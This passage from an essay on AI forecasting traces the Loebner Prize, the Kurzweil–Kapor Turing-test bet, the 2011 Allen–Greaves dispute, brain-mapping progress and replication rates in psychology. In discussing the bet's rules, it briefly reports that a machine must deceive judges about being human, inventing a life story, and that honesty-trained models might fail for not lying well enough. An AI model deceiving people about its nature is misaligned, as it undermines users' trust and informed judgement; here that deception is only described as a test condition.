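The contest's later record supports Shieber. In 1992 the field shrank from six programs to three, and Weintraub's won again. The organisers lifted the restriction on topics in 1995, and Loebner (2003), in a letter to *Salon*, asked critics how the contest now differed from the exercise Turing had described. The contest ran until 2019, and nobody ever won the $100,000. Mitsuku, a chatbot that ran on handwritten rules, won the last four contests. During those four years, researchers at Google published the neural network design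 behind today's language models, and OpenAI released GPT-2, an early model of this kind.

Anyone who relied on the Loebner Prize to measure the state of the art would have missed both. The 2018 entries would have looked much the same whether conversing machines were seven or seventy years away, so the likelihood ratio between those two timelines was close to 1. The contest may have had some of the benefits Loebner hoped for, such as making the Turing test better known, but the main ideas behind language models came from elsewhere.

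### The terms of the bet

Kurzweil and Kapor agreed on a much harder test. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicts that no computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil disputes this. The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet.

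*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. A three-person committee has one member for each side and a third whom those two choose. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the machine and the three foils by text for two hours each, for a total of 24 hours. The interviews may cover any subject. Neither the machine nor the foils have to tell the truth about themselves, so the machine may invent a life story.

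To pass, the machine has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- Each judge ranks the four candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human), and the machine's median rank must equal or exceed the median ranks of at least two of the three foils.

The ranking matters because judges can call as many candidates human as they like. If all three judges called all four candidates human but ranked the machine last, the machine would meet the first condition and fail the second.

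### Kurzweil's case

In his opening essay for the bet, Kurzweil argued that a machine would pass once it had the brain's computing power, the brain's methods and an education. He estimated the computing power by multiplying the number of neurons by the connections per neuron and the operations that each connection performs in a second:

**10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second**

Kurzweil expected computers to reach this speed cheaply well before 2029, because their power was growing exponentially. *Response to Mitchell Kapor’s “Why I Think I Will Win”* (Kurzweil, 2002) put the doubling time at one year. He added that the rate of fundamental technical change was itself doubling every decade, so that the next thirty years would bring as much progress as 140 years at the 2002 rate. Even on his own assumption, that figure is too high, because it treats each decade as if it ran at its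 final rate from the start, which was two, four and eight times the 2002 rate for the three decades. With smooth growth, the total is about 100 years.

Fast computers would still need software, which Kurzweil expected to come from reverse engineering the brain. Researchers would scan the brain in increasing detail, eventually from the inside with tiny devices travelling through the capillaries, and use the scans to build working models of one region after another. He regarded the existing models of some regions as proof that this was feasible.

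In this plan, the finished machine would have human abilities, including the ability to think, because its design was copied from the brain. It would start with no knowledge and learn largely by reading books and other printed material.

### Kapor's case

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) argues that a clever judge could tell that a machine had not lived a human life. People have bodies and senses, and their memories and identities grow out of physical experience. Kapor also holds that emotion is at least as basic as thought and limits what a person can think. A computer has none of this, so a judge could expose it by asking about the experiences that matter most to people.

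Kapor's most specific objection concerns reading. Most human knowledge, he writes, comes from experience, and much of it is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words, so a machine cannot get it from books. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT or winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, because he thought both depended on recalling facts. An IBM system did win at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, when no machine was close to winning the bet, so his distinction was useful for at least a decade.

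Kapor also doubted that anyone understood the brain well enough to copy it. The brain interacts closely with the endocrine system, which helps regulate emotion through hormones, and he considered the details "still virtually unknown". Kurzweil was therefore assuming that information processing was enough to explain human mental activity. Kapor expected scientists to abandon the comparison between brains and computers, as they had abandoned earlier metaphors. One of his examples was the heart as a pump, but that description is accurate.

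Kapor's historical evidence was better. In the 1980s investors put money into expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, and many of the companies failed when the programs did not work outside narrow fields. Kurzweil agreed about expert systems but said that future AI would not use them. He expected it to recognise patterns through many simple, self-organising processes running in parallel, as he believed the brain did. He thought hormones added little complexity because the endocrine system is far simpler than the network of neurons and carries much less information.

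Kurzweil called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling argument. He replied that machines would have bodies and would learn by dealing with people directly and by observing human interaction on the web.

### How the precursors turned out

Kurzweil and Kapor both gave brain science a central place. Kurzweil's forecast relied on it to supply the design for a conversing machine. Kapor treated ignorance about the brain as a reason to doubt Kurzweil's date, though he did not say that such a machine must copy a brain. Someone who read both essays in 2002 would reasonably have decided to follow neuroscience.

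The last column of the table covers the language models that have passed five-minute tests. It does not cover the two-hour interviews the bet requires.

| Precursor | Named by | Achieved by late 2026? | Did the models need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second | Kurzweil | Yes, in supercomputers from about 2013 | They needed great computing power, but for training |
| Working models of the brain's regions | Kurzweil | Only in part | No |
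| Scanning from inside the capillaries | Kurzweil | No | No |
| Learning by reading | Kurzweil | Yes | Yes |
| A human-like body and senses | Kapor | No | No |
| Emotion | Kapor | No agreed way to tell | They needed to write about it convincingly |
| Knowledge that no book contains | Kapor | Partly | Less than he expected |
| Understanding how brain and hormones interact | Kapor | Only in part | No |

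The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2 exceeded Kurzweil's figure for computing power in 2013, about twelve years before language models passed the short tests, so reaching that speed was not enough. A language model also does not need that speed to hold a conversation. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It performs roughly two operations per parameter for each word or piece of a word it writes. At ten pieces a second, that is 3.5 × 10¹² operations a second, nearly 6,000 times less than Kurzweil's estimate for a brain.

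Training took much more computation. GPT-3 required about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would have taken a machine running at Kurzweil's speed about six months, and later models required far more. Kurzweil was right that conversing machines would have to wait for much more powerful computers. But he based the requirement on how fast a brain runs, whereas the main obstacle was the total computation needed for learning.

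Brain scanning has fallen far short of Kurzweil's plan. Surgeons have placed electrodes in a large vein beside the motor cortex, which controls movement, but nobody has scanned a brain with devices moving through its capillaries. Neuroscientists have mapped all the connections in a fruit fly's brain but not in a human's. Researchers built language models without such a scan or a complete map of the human brain's connections.

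Kurzweil had expected engineers to build a machine with human abilities and then let it read. Developers of language models instead started with a network that could do almost nothing, trained it to predict text, and found that it had learned to answer questions, follow an argument and write in different styles. Training on text supplied most of what Kurzweil had expected to get from the brain.

Kurzweil deserves some credit for the kind of machine he described. Language models recognise patterns instead of applying handwritten rules, and they run many simple operations in parallel. Neurons also inspired the original neural networks. But Kurzweil expected "a complex system of systems", with different methods for different parts, like the brain, whereas a typical language model repeats one basic design in layer after layer.

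Kapor's argument from tacit knowledge failed earlier than he would have expected, though it may not have failed completely. He was thinking mainly of books, but the web also contains a huge number of ordinary people's accounts of their illnesses, meals, quarrels and embarrassments. No single account conveys what it is like to have a body, but together they seem to contain enough for a machine to talk about having one. Developers also train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, which can teach the models unwritten rules about what people find natural or rude.

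A five-minute conversation is only a weak test of Kapor's claim, however. He had in mind a clever judge determined to expose the machine. Over two hours, that judge could ask for small physical details, return to them later and look for inconsistencies. If text leaves out something important about human experience, such an interview is more likely to reveal it than a short chat with a student.

The shared emphasis on the brain could have misled a forecaster. Suppose that in 2019 she gave human-level conversation a 20 per cent chance within ten years, and thought there was a 90 per cent chance that a machine arriving in that time would depend on scanning the brain from inside its capillaries. As in the earlier table of routes, the chance of seeing progress is 95 per cent if the machine is coming by that route and 50 per cent otherwise. Finding no such scanners, she would have cut her forecast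 to about 5 per cent. Models passed the five-minute tests about six years later. Her arithmetic would have been correct, but nearly all of the reduction would have come from her belief that the machine would probably need the scanners.

### Forecasts of the outcome

The bet has three years left, and passing a shorter test does not settle it. In June 2014 the organisers of a Turing test announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. Kurzweil did not claim victory, according to Business Insider's *Ray Kurzweil Says He Didn't Actually Win The Longest-Running Bet* (2014). A program had used a similar disguise in 1991, when it fooled one of the Loebner judges by imitating a seven-year-old. In both cases a judge could attribute odd answers to the speaker's age.

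Forecasters think Kurzweil is more likely than not to win, but they disagree about how likely. By the end of October 2025, 525 people had contributed to Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) on the forecasting site Metaculus, and their combined estimate was 85 per cent. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, were less confident. In July 2025 the price in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* implied a 60 per cent chance. In November a similar market, listed alongside *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*, implied 52 per cent.

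Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), is closer to the traders' view. Its median date in October 2025 was May 2029, which implies only slightly more than an even chance before 2030. The tests are not identical, and only 175 people answered this question, but the difference from 85 per cent is large for such similar achievements.

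Some of the uncertainty has little to do with whether AI can converse. The July market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. Commenters on Manifold's *AGI When?* point out that developers train their models to be honest, while the bet requires a machine to pretend to be a person for hours. A capable model might still fail because nobody had trained it to lie well enough. The commenters also suggest that one of the men might concede without a test.

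A machine could also give itself away by being too capable, as Cynthia Clay seemed to do when she talked about Shakespeare. Kurzweil anticipated this kind of difficulty in 2002, arguing that a machine would have to exceed human intelligence to pass for human, because inventing a life and defending it under questioning is harder than describing a real one.

The scoring also leaves a surprising amount to chance. Suppose the judges cannot tell the machine from the foils, and each judge ranks the four candidates at random and declares only the lowest to be a machine. The machine then passes a trial with probability 9/16, or about 56 per cent, because it has to match or beat two of the three foils and will often rank too low by bad luck.

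The rules require at least three trials in each session but do not specify how many the machine must pass. With three independent trials, a perfect imitator has a 92 per cent chance of success if one pass is enough and an 18 per cent chance if it must pass all three. The bet's committee must write the detailed procedures, and the number of passes it requires could affect the result as much as any remaining difference between the machine and a person.

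## The 2011 dispute over slow progress in brain science

Kapor had treated ignorance about the brain as one of several reasons to doubt Kurzweil's date. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves made it their main argument in a *Technology Review* article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". The article disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by about 2045. Here the singularity means the point at which machines become so much more intelligent than people that nobody can predict what follows. Allen and Greaves accepted that it might come one day, but they thought brain science was moving too slowly for it to come that soon.

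### Three ways to get the software

In outline, following AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, the argument runs:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a copy of a brain, or from building an equivalent from scratch.
3. Scientists are unlikely to understand the brain well enough by 2045.
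4. They are unlikely to copy one by then, because even with a good scan they would need to understand how the parts behave.
5. AI researchers are unlikely to build an equivalent from scratch by then.
6. Human-level AI is therefore unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves sometimes made a stronger claim. In *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes both sides at length, they write that such software requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". If that were true, nobody could build the machine from scratch without first doing the brain science, so the three routes would not be separate.

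The more cautious version rules out human-level AI only if every route fails. Suppose a reader is 95 per cent sure that understanding won't come in time, 95 per cent sure that copying won't, and 70 per cent sure that nobody will build an equivalent from scratch. If these are independent, the probability that all three routes fail is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.7, or about 63 per cent. Most of her remaining doubt comes from building from scratch, the route least affected by the state of brain science.

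### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves expected slow progress because of what they called the complexity brake. As researchers go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more elaborate theories to explain it. In the passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that neuroscientists find more variation among neurons the closer they look, and have to revise what they thought they knew. They also argued, in extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, that big conceptual advances in such fields come irregularly and not when people predict them.

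They conceded that the growth in complexity must eventually end, because the brain has a finite number of neurons and obeys physical laws. The brake can therefore delay an understanding of the brain but not prevent it, and a forecaster needs to know how long the delay is.

Some simple arithmetic shows what that depends on. Suppose that in 2011 neuroscientists could list tasks that would take them G years at a steady pace, and that each year of work revealed a further q years of tasks. The total time is then:

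**G + qG + q²G + … = G / (1 − q)**

This holds as long as q is below 1; otherwise the work never ends. If G is 20 years and q is 0.25, the work takes about 27 years and ends in 2038. If q is 0.5, it takes 40 years and ends in 2051. Neuroscientists had 34 years until 2045, so they would miss that deadline if q were above about 0.41. Allen and Greaves gave good reasons to think that q is above zero, but no way to tell whether it is 0.25 or 0.5.

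Forecasters can also easily count the brake twice. When neuroscientists discover an unexpected layer of complexity, they learn that the goal was always further away than they believed. A forecaster who expects such discoveries should allow for them when she first sets her date. If they then turn up at the expected rate, she has no reason to push the date back again. The brake is a sound objection to a forecast that made no such allowance, but a weak one otherwise.

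### Pace and quantity

Kurzweil (2011) replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the 2005 book whose title he was mocking. Kurzweil's substantive answers were about how fast progress would be and how much there was to learn.

Allen and Greaves had objected that Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", his claim that information technology improves exponentially, only described the past and could stop holding. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule in a gas, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the whole gas very precisely. Likewise, he argued, individual projects are unpredictable, but the price and performance of computers follow a smooth trend. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, pressure grew to find another technology that would continue the trend.

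The comparison suits computing better than neuroscience, because thousands of computing projects contribute to a quantity that anyone can measure. Neuroscience has no agreed unit of understanding, and if Allen and Greaves were right that progress depends on a few large conceptual advances, those advances may be too few to average out as molecules do.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, argued that Allen and Greaves faced the same difficulty. Slow progress and a long way to go do not by themselves show that a field will miss a particular date. To judge that, a forecaster would need comparable measures of how much brain science and AI had achieved and how fast each was advancing. Allen and Greaves offered only qualitative claims, and equally qualified people disagreed with them. The neuroscientist David Linden had been a little more specific that July. He held that understanding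 of the brain grows linearly, not exponentially, according to the blogger Lincoln Cannon (2011) in *The Singularity Doesn't Require Understanding*. But a field that advances at a constant speed will still meet a given date if little enough work remains, and Linden's claim does not specify how much remains.

Kurzweil thought brain science had less far to go than it seemed. He took Allen to be saying that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique, and called that impossible because the brain's design has to fit in the genome. In an earlier essay, Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he had estimated that removing repetition shrinks the genome from 800 million bytes to 23 million, which made it smaller than Microsoft Word. So little information can produce 100 trillion connections only if the brain repeats its patterns on an enormous scale. He estimated that the cortex has about a billion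 pattern-recognising mechanisms.

The genome limits the length of the instructions for building a brain, which is a fair reply to anyone who thinks each circuit needs its own theory. But the effects of short instructions can still be hard to work out. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people have studied their consequences for centuries. The estimate also doesn't help someone who wants to copy an adult's brain, which contains everything its owner has learned. Kurzweil himself estimates that describing the connections alone takes a million times more data than the genome contains.

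Kurzweil also denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain without understanding it. As in 2002, he wanted AI researchers to borrow the brain's methods. He added that much of AI had so far progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions. That remark was a minor part of his case, but it was the best guide to how AI developed over the next fifteen years.

### Copying without understanding

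The economist Robin Hanson attacked the premise about copying in *Allen & Greaves On Ems*, on Overcoming Bias. Allen and Greaves had argued that nobody could simulate a bird's flight from a diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. They said researchers had made hundreds of attempts to link simulated neurons, and that none had worked without a great deal of knowledge about what the neurons were for.

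Hanson answered that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a bird's body would fly even if its makers didn't understand flight. A century earlier, engineers could not simulate a bird in such detail, but they could work out general principles, so they built aeroplanes. He thought understanding is useful because it helps an engineer see which details she can leave out. An engineer who can include every detail doesn't need that understanding, just as anyone can play a recording of a song without understanding the song. He expected computers to improve enough within a century to simulate a whole brain by brute force. Cannon (2011) similarly argued in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning already lets people model systems they do not understand.

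But a recording only has to repeat one performance, while a copied brain has to respond properly to situations the original never met. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which does so by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

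Hanson was proposing an emulation, so the difference between a brain and a recording does not refute his argument. It does show that someone has to measure the brain's details before a computer can preserve them, and Hanson's forecast was about the power of computers, not microscopes. One commenter, a biologist, also suspected that long-term memory is more fragile than moment-to-moment thought and might be harder to transfer.

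### From a dead brain to a working model

Copying is the one route for which brain science is plainly a precursor. It has five stages:

1. Scan the brain. Researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope.
2. Trace the neurons. Software follows each one from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the junctions where it passes signals to others. People then correct the errors, which is called proofreading. The finished map is a connectome.
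3. Model the neurons. Researchers decide how each neuron and synapse behaves electrically.
4. Simulate. A computer runs the model, ideally connected to a simulated body.
5. Validate. Researchers compare the model with recordings from living animals, including their responses when someone deliberately switches particular neurons on or off.

Scanning and tracing have improved most. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish, thanks to faster microscopes and AI that does much of the tracing. Modelling is harder because, as Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the neurons.

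Validation is in the worst position. Nobody has simultaneously recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at single-neuron resolution. The closest attempts covered about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons, usually too slowly to detect individual signals. Zanichelli and colleagues expect maps of much larger brains to become feasible while recordings from those brains stay sparse.

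| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map | Most advanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system (1986) | 136 detailed neurons that produce one kind of crawling |
| Adult fruit fly | 166,700 | Whole brain (2024); brain and nerve cord (2026) | Whole brain, with simplified neurons and no learning |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain (2025) | Detailed patches of cortex, with partly inferred wiring |
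| Human | About 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain (2024) | Networks of near-human size, without a real human's wiring |

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best evidence for Allen and Greaves's view. White and colleagues published its connectome in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand on printed photographs. Forty years later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm, even though it has only 300 neurons. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model, reproduces little of the worm's behaviour beyond its zigzag path towards a chemical it likes.

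Randi and colleagues found one reason in 2023, when they switched on individual neurons with light and measured the effect on others, across 23,433 pairs. The anatomy was insufficient, as Allen and Greaves had argued, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses, so signals often travelled differently from what the wiring suggested. Some of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that are missing from all the worm models Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed.

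Some of the forty years reflect a lack of effort and tools, however. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Biologists could not switch on a worm's neurons with light until 2005.

Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, without modelling the biology. The networks could predict the worms' brain activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. The group estimated that predicting roughly nine times further ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. Collecting that many is a problem of money and labour more than of theory.

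### The fly, the mouse and the digital sphinx

Research on the fruit fly gives Hanson more support. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, after 33 person-years of proofreading. Shiu and colleagues turned it into a crude working model. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its synapse count by a single number, which they found by trial and error. The model still correctly predicted how some of the circuits for feeding and grooming respond. Allen and Greaves were wrong about these circuits when they said in 2011 that such models were impossible without knowing what the neurons do.

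The map that Berg, Beckett and colleagues published in September 2026, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*, adds the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. Modellers can use it to connect a simulated brain to a simulated body. Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, had already put a model of the female brain into a virtual body in March 2026, and the body walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), this simulated fly can't form memories, because the model has no rules for changing its synapses.

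Lifelike movement can be weak evidence that a brain model is right. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues, including Bingni Brunton, connected the wiring of a worm to the simulated body of a fly and trained an additional neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked like a fly, although worms have no legs. If a trained adapter can produce a convincing walk from the wrong animal's nervous system, then a convincing walk through such an adapter is about as likely when the brain model is wrong as when it is right, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

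Mineault makes a similar complaint about the virtual flies that members of the public built from the new connectome. The fly that plays the video game Beat Saber had learned a single track, could play no other, and made little use of its eyes. He concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly.

In mammals, researchers are still scanning and tracing small samples. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex finished in 2025 contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. That is nearly as many neurons as in a fly's brain, but the sample is a fragment, and fibres run in and out of it on every side. People have proofread only a small fraction of it. Current projects aim at ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 per cent of a mouse's brain. In the human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, people have fully proofread 104 of some 16,000 neurons.

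Zanichelli and colleagues propose starting with worms, fish and flies. Researchers would collect wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual animals, find out which details an emulation needs, and learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its structure. They could then apply those rules to mammals, whose brains they can map but not fully record. MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from one of the laboratories behind the 2026 fly map, lists the mouse and eventually humans as future targets but gives no dates.

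### Drawing a line through the maps

The largest complete connectome grew from 300 neurons in 1986 to 166,700 in a 2026 map of a fly, a factor of about 556, or one doubling every 4.4 years. The human brain has about 516,000 times as many neurons as the fly map, which is 19 more doublings. If this trend continued, the first complete human connectome would appear in about 2110. To have one by 2045, researchers would have to double the number of neurons mapped every year.

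This extrapolation is not very reliable, because it uses only two data points and changing the starting point shifts the projected date by four decades. In 2020 a team published a map of about 25,000 neurons in part of a fly's brain. Starting from that map instead of the worm's gives a doubling every 2.2 years and a human connectome in about 2068.

Costs are just as hard to extrapolate. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. Mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a young fish, so $100 is probably too low for now. But a government that badly wanted a mouse connectome could pay for one well ahead of the trend.

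Even so, this evidence justifies considerable confidence that nobody will emulate a human brain within ten years. Copying a particular brain requires a map at synaptic resolution. To finish one by 2036, the size of completed maps would have to double about every six months, which would leave no time for the later stages. The evidence is too limited to predict when emulation will happen. Forty years after the worm was mapped, nobody has emulated it, and one unfinished case is not enough to estimate how long the lag will be for a mouse or a person.

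The maps also don't justify a date for AI built in some other way. Brain mapping has itself partly depended on AI. Tracing whole fly brains became practical because AI could recognise neurons in images, so anyone waiting for brain maps as an early sign of capable AI had the order wrong. Better AI could also bring a human connectome forward by decades, which is another reason to distrust both lines.

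### The premise that failed

Language models are direct evidence against the claim that advanced software requires a prior understanding of cognition, since their developers built them without one. The complexity brake slows efforts to explain cognition, because a discovery such as a new kind of neuron forces neuroscientists to revise their theories. It did little to slow language models, because developers can get a better model by training a larger network on more text, without a theory to revise.

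Allen and Greaves could fairly reply that they were discussing software capable of setting off a singularity, which would take much more than holding a conversation. But some of the abilities they thought were missing in 2011 were quite modest, such as inferring that a tightrope walker has an excellent sense of balance. Today's language models make such inferences easily. A commenter in the forum discussion *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* responded to the example by saying that once AI could do that, "Strong AI", meaning AI with general human abilities, was probably not far off.

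Their doubts about understanding and copying the brain by 2045 have held up well so far, and the worm and the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex support them. Machines that can converse do not refute their conclusion, since it concerned the whole range of human abilities and the deadline is 19 years away. But there is now much less reason to believe it. The reader who began at 63 per cent may still be 95 per cent sure that the brain will not be understood in time, and 95 per cent sure that it will not be copied. If language models have lowered her confidence that nobody will build an equivalent from scratch from 70 per cent to 20, her confidence in the conclusion falls to about 18 per cent, even though her opinion of brain science has not changed.

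## How progress in psychology and cognitive science has been measured

Allen and Greaves judged that brain science was moving slowly, but they had no unit for measuring its pace. Researchers have proposed several measures of progress in psychology and cognitive science that forecasters could use. These measures often give conflicting results because "progress" in these sciences can mean more reliable findings, better explanations, or methods that engineers can use.

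Hermann Ebbinghaus measured forgetting around 1880, and later researchers confirmed that people forget quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists still disagree about why. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, notes that some attribute forgetting mainly to the decay of memories and others mainly to interference between them. An engineer who wants a computer to remember a conversation can store the text without knowing which explanation is right.

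Only usable methods directly help people build AI. Reliable findings and good explanations matter to an AI forecaster mainly when they lead to such methods, which they often don't.

### Reliable findings

Researchers test whether a finding is reliable by repeating the study with new participants or new data and checking whether the effect appears again. In *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, the Open Science Collaboration (2015) repeated 100 studies from articles published in three leading psychology journals in 2008 (Science in the Classroom, *Good science is reproducible science*). Of the original studies, 97 per cent had statistically significant results, meaning they would be unusual if there were no effect. Only 36 per cent of the repeats did, and their effects were on average half as large as the originals. About 50 per cent of the repeats succeeded in cognitive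 psychology, compared with about 25 per cent in social psychology.

Later projects found somewhat higher rates. In 2018 Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychology findings, each in dozens of samples, and about half replicated. In the same year Camerer and colleagues repeated 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and 13 replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. It replicated 49 per cent of the papers overall and the same share of the 58 psychology papers.

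The typical effect in those psychology papers shrank from a correlation of 0.29 to 0.11. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so the typical effect fell from about 8 per cent of the variation to about 1 per cent. Some shrinkage was inevitable because Tyner and colleagues repeated only positive results, and chance had inflated some of those.

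The success rate also depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions across all the disciplines and got rates from 29 to 75 per cent. They add that a failed replication does not prove the original wrong. A successful one does not prove that the researchers interpreted their result correctly either, since both studies may share the same faulty measure.

The projects sampled different journals in different ways, so the difference between 36 per cent for 2008 and 49 per cent for 2009–2018 does not show that psychology became more reliable. Tyner and colleagues also found no significant trend by year within their own period. The papers they sampled are too old to show much about whether psychologists' more recent reforms, such as registering a study's plan in advance, have worked.

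A low replication rate should make a forecaster discount reports of progress. Suppose again that she gives human-level conversation a 20 per cent chance within ten years, and puts the probability of real progress in some precursor at 0.8 if the machine is near and 0.5 if it is not. Suppose also that when there is no real progress, there is an even chance that psychologists will publish a striking but false finding that she takes for it. The probability that she sees apparent progress is then:

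- 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 if the machine is near
- 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if it is not

The likelihood ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.2, and apparent progress raises her forecast to 23 per cent instead of 29. If she sees no progress, her forecast still drops to 9 per cent, because false findings do not make a real advance harder to notice. Forecasters might be able to discount findings more selectively. The project behind the 2026 results also studied how well people and machines can predict which findings will replicate. It involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

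A high replication rate would make reports of progress more trustworthy, but not more relevant to AI. An effect that accounts for 1 per cent of the variation between people can be real and still be almost useless for predicting what one person will say next.

### A field without a common theory

Cognitive science began as a collaboration between psychology, AI, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, asked whether these disciplines had merged into one science. They examined four things:

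- the affiliations of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*
- the journals that it cites and that cite it
- the subjects in which cognitive science faculty had taken their doctorates
- undergraduate courses in North America

They concluded that psychology had largely absorbed cognitive science's publications and that universities did not agree on what to teach in the subject. In their view, the disciplines had worked side by side but never combined into a coherent field.

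Agreement on a theory comes closest to measuring whether explanations have improved, because a mature science usually has a theory that most of its members accept. A forecaster who expected engineers to write out the rules of human thought by hand would have found the level of agreement in psychology and cognitive science discouraging.

Several cognitive scientists replied in the field's other main journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*. Most of them accepted that psychology was dominant but disputed that the field had failed. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, reports asking two of the founders whether they had wanted a single integrated theory. Don Norman said he had never believed there would be one. Allan Collins said they had just thought AI, psychology and computational linguistics were addressing related issues and needed a shared journal. Goldstone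 (2019), in *Becoming cognitive science*, defended the field on nearly opposite grounds, arguing that it has a coherent subject, namely what minds are, where they come from and how they work. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, argued that Núñez et al. had used the wrong criteria and that the field was thriving.

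Other replies questioned the data. *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) examined *Topics in Cognitive Science* and found much more variety. Anthropology had almost disappeared from the journal that Núñez and colleagues studied, but it appeared in 13 of the 42 special topics that *Topics* had published. Schunn objected that the citation analysis sorted journals into a tree, which places each journal on a single branch, when a journal that draws on several disciplines should link to several branches. He also doubted that physics, with its settled introductory courses, was a fair standard for such a young field. The finding about psychology has held up better than the verdict of failure. A later comparison of keywords and authors' departments is titled *Cognitive Science is (largely) Psychological Science*.

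Most of this dispute is about whether a science of the mind ought to be unified. It does not settle whether explanations of the mind have improved, since researchers can agree on a poor theory or learn a great deal while defending several. The absence of a common theory counts against a near-term AI forecast only if building the AI requires one, and developers built language models without one.

A more useful figure for a forecaster, also from Gentner, is the share of papers submitted to *Cognitive Science* from AI and computer science, which fell from 25.3 per cent in the early 2000s to 11.6 per cent in the late 2010s. She regretted this and pointed out that many AI researchers now worked in industry, on projects that did not require them to think about the nature of cognition. The fall suggests that AI researchers had found a route that did not need cognitive science, at least as much as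 it suggests that AI was losing its scientific foundations. Citations from AI papers to psychology would test this more directly. On the first reading, the fall is evidence for a smaller w, the share of near-term arrivals that need the precursor, and a forecaster with a smaller w should worry less about slow progress in cognitive science.

### Papers that displace earlier work

The disruption index measures how far a paper replaces the work it builds on. If later researchers cite the new paper and stop citing its references, they presumably no longer need the older work. As Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, the index is:

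**(F − B) / (F + B + R)**

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Researchers usually count papers published in the five years after the new one. If F is 10, B is 30 and R is 60, the index is −0.2. The index ranges from −1, for a paper that consolidates earlier work, to 1, for a paper that displaces it.

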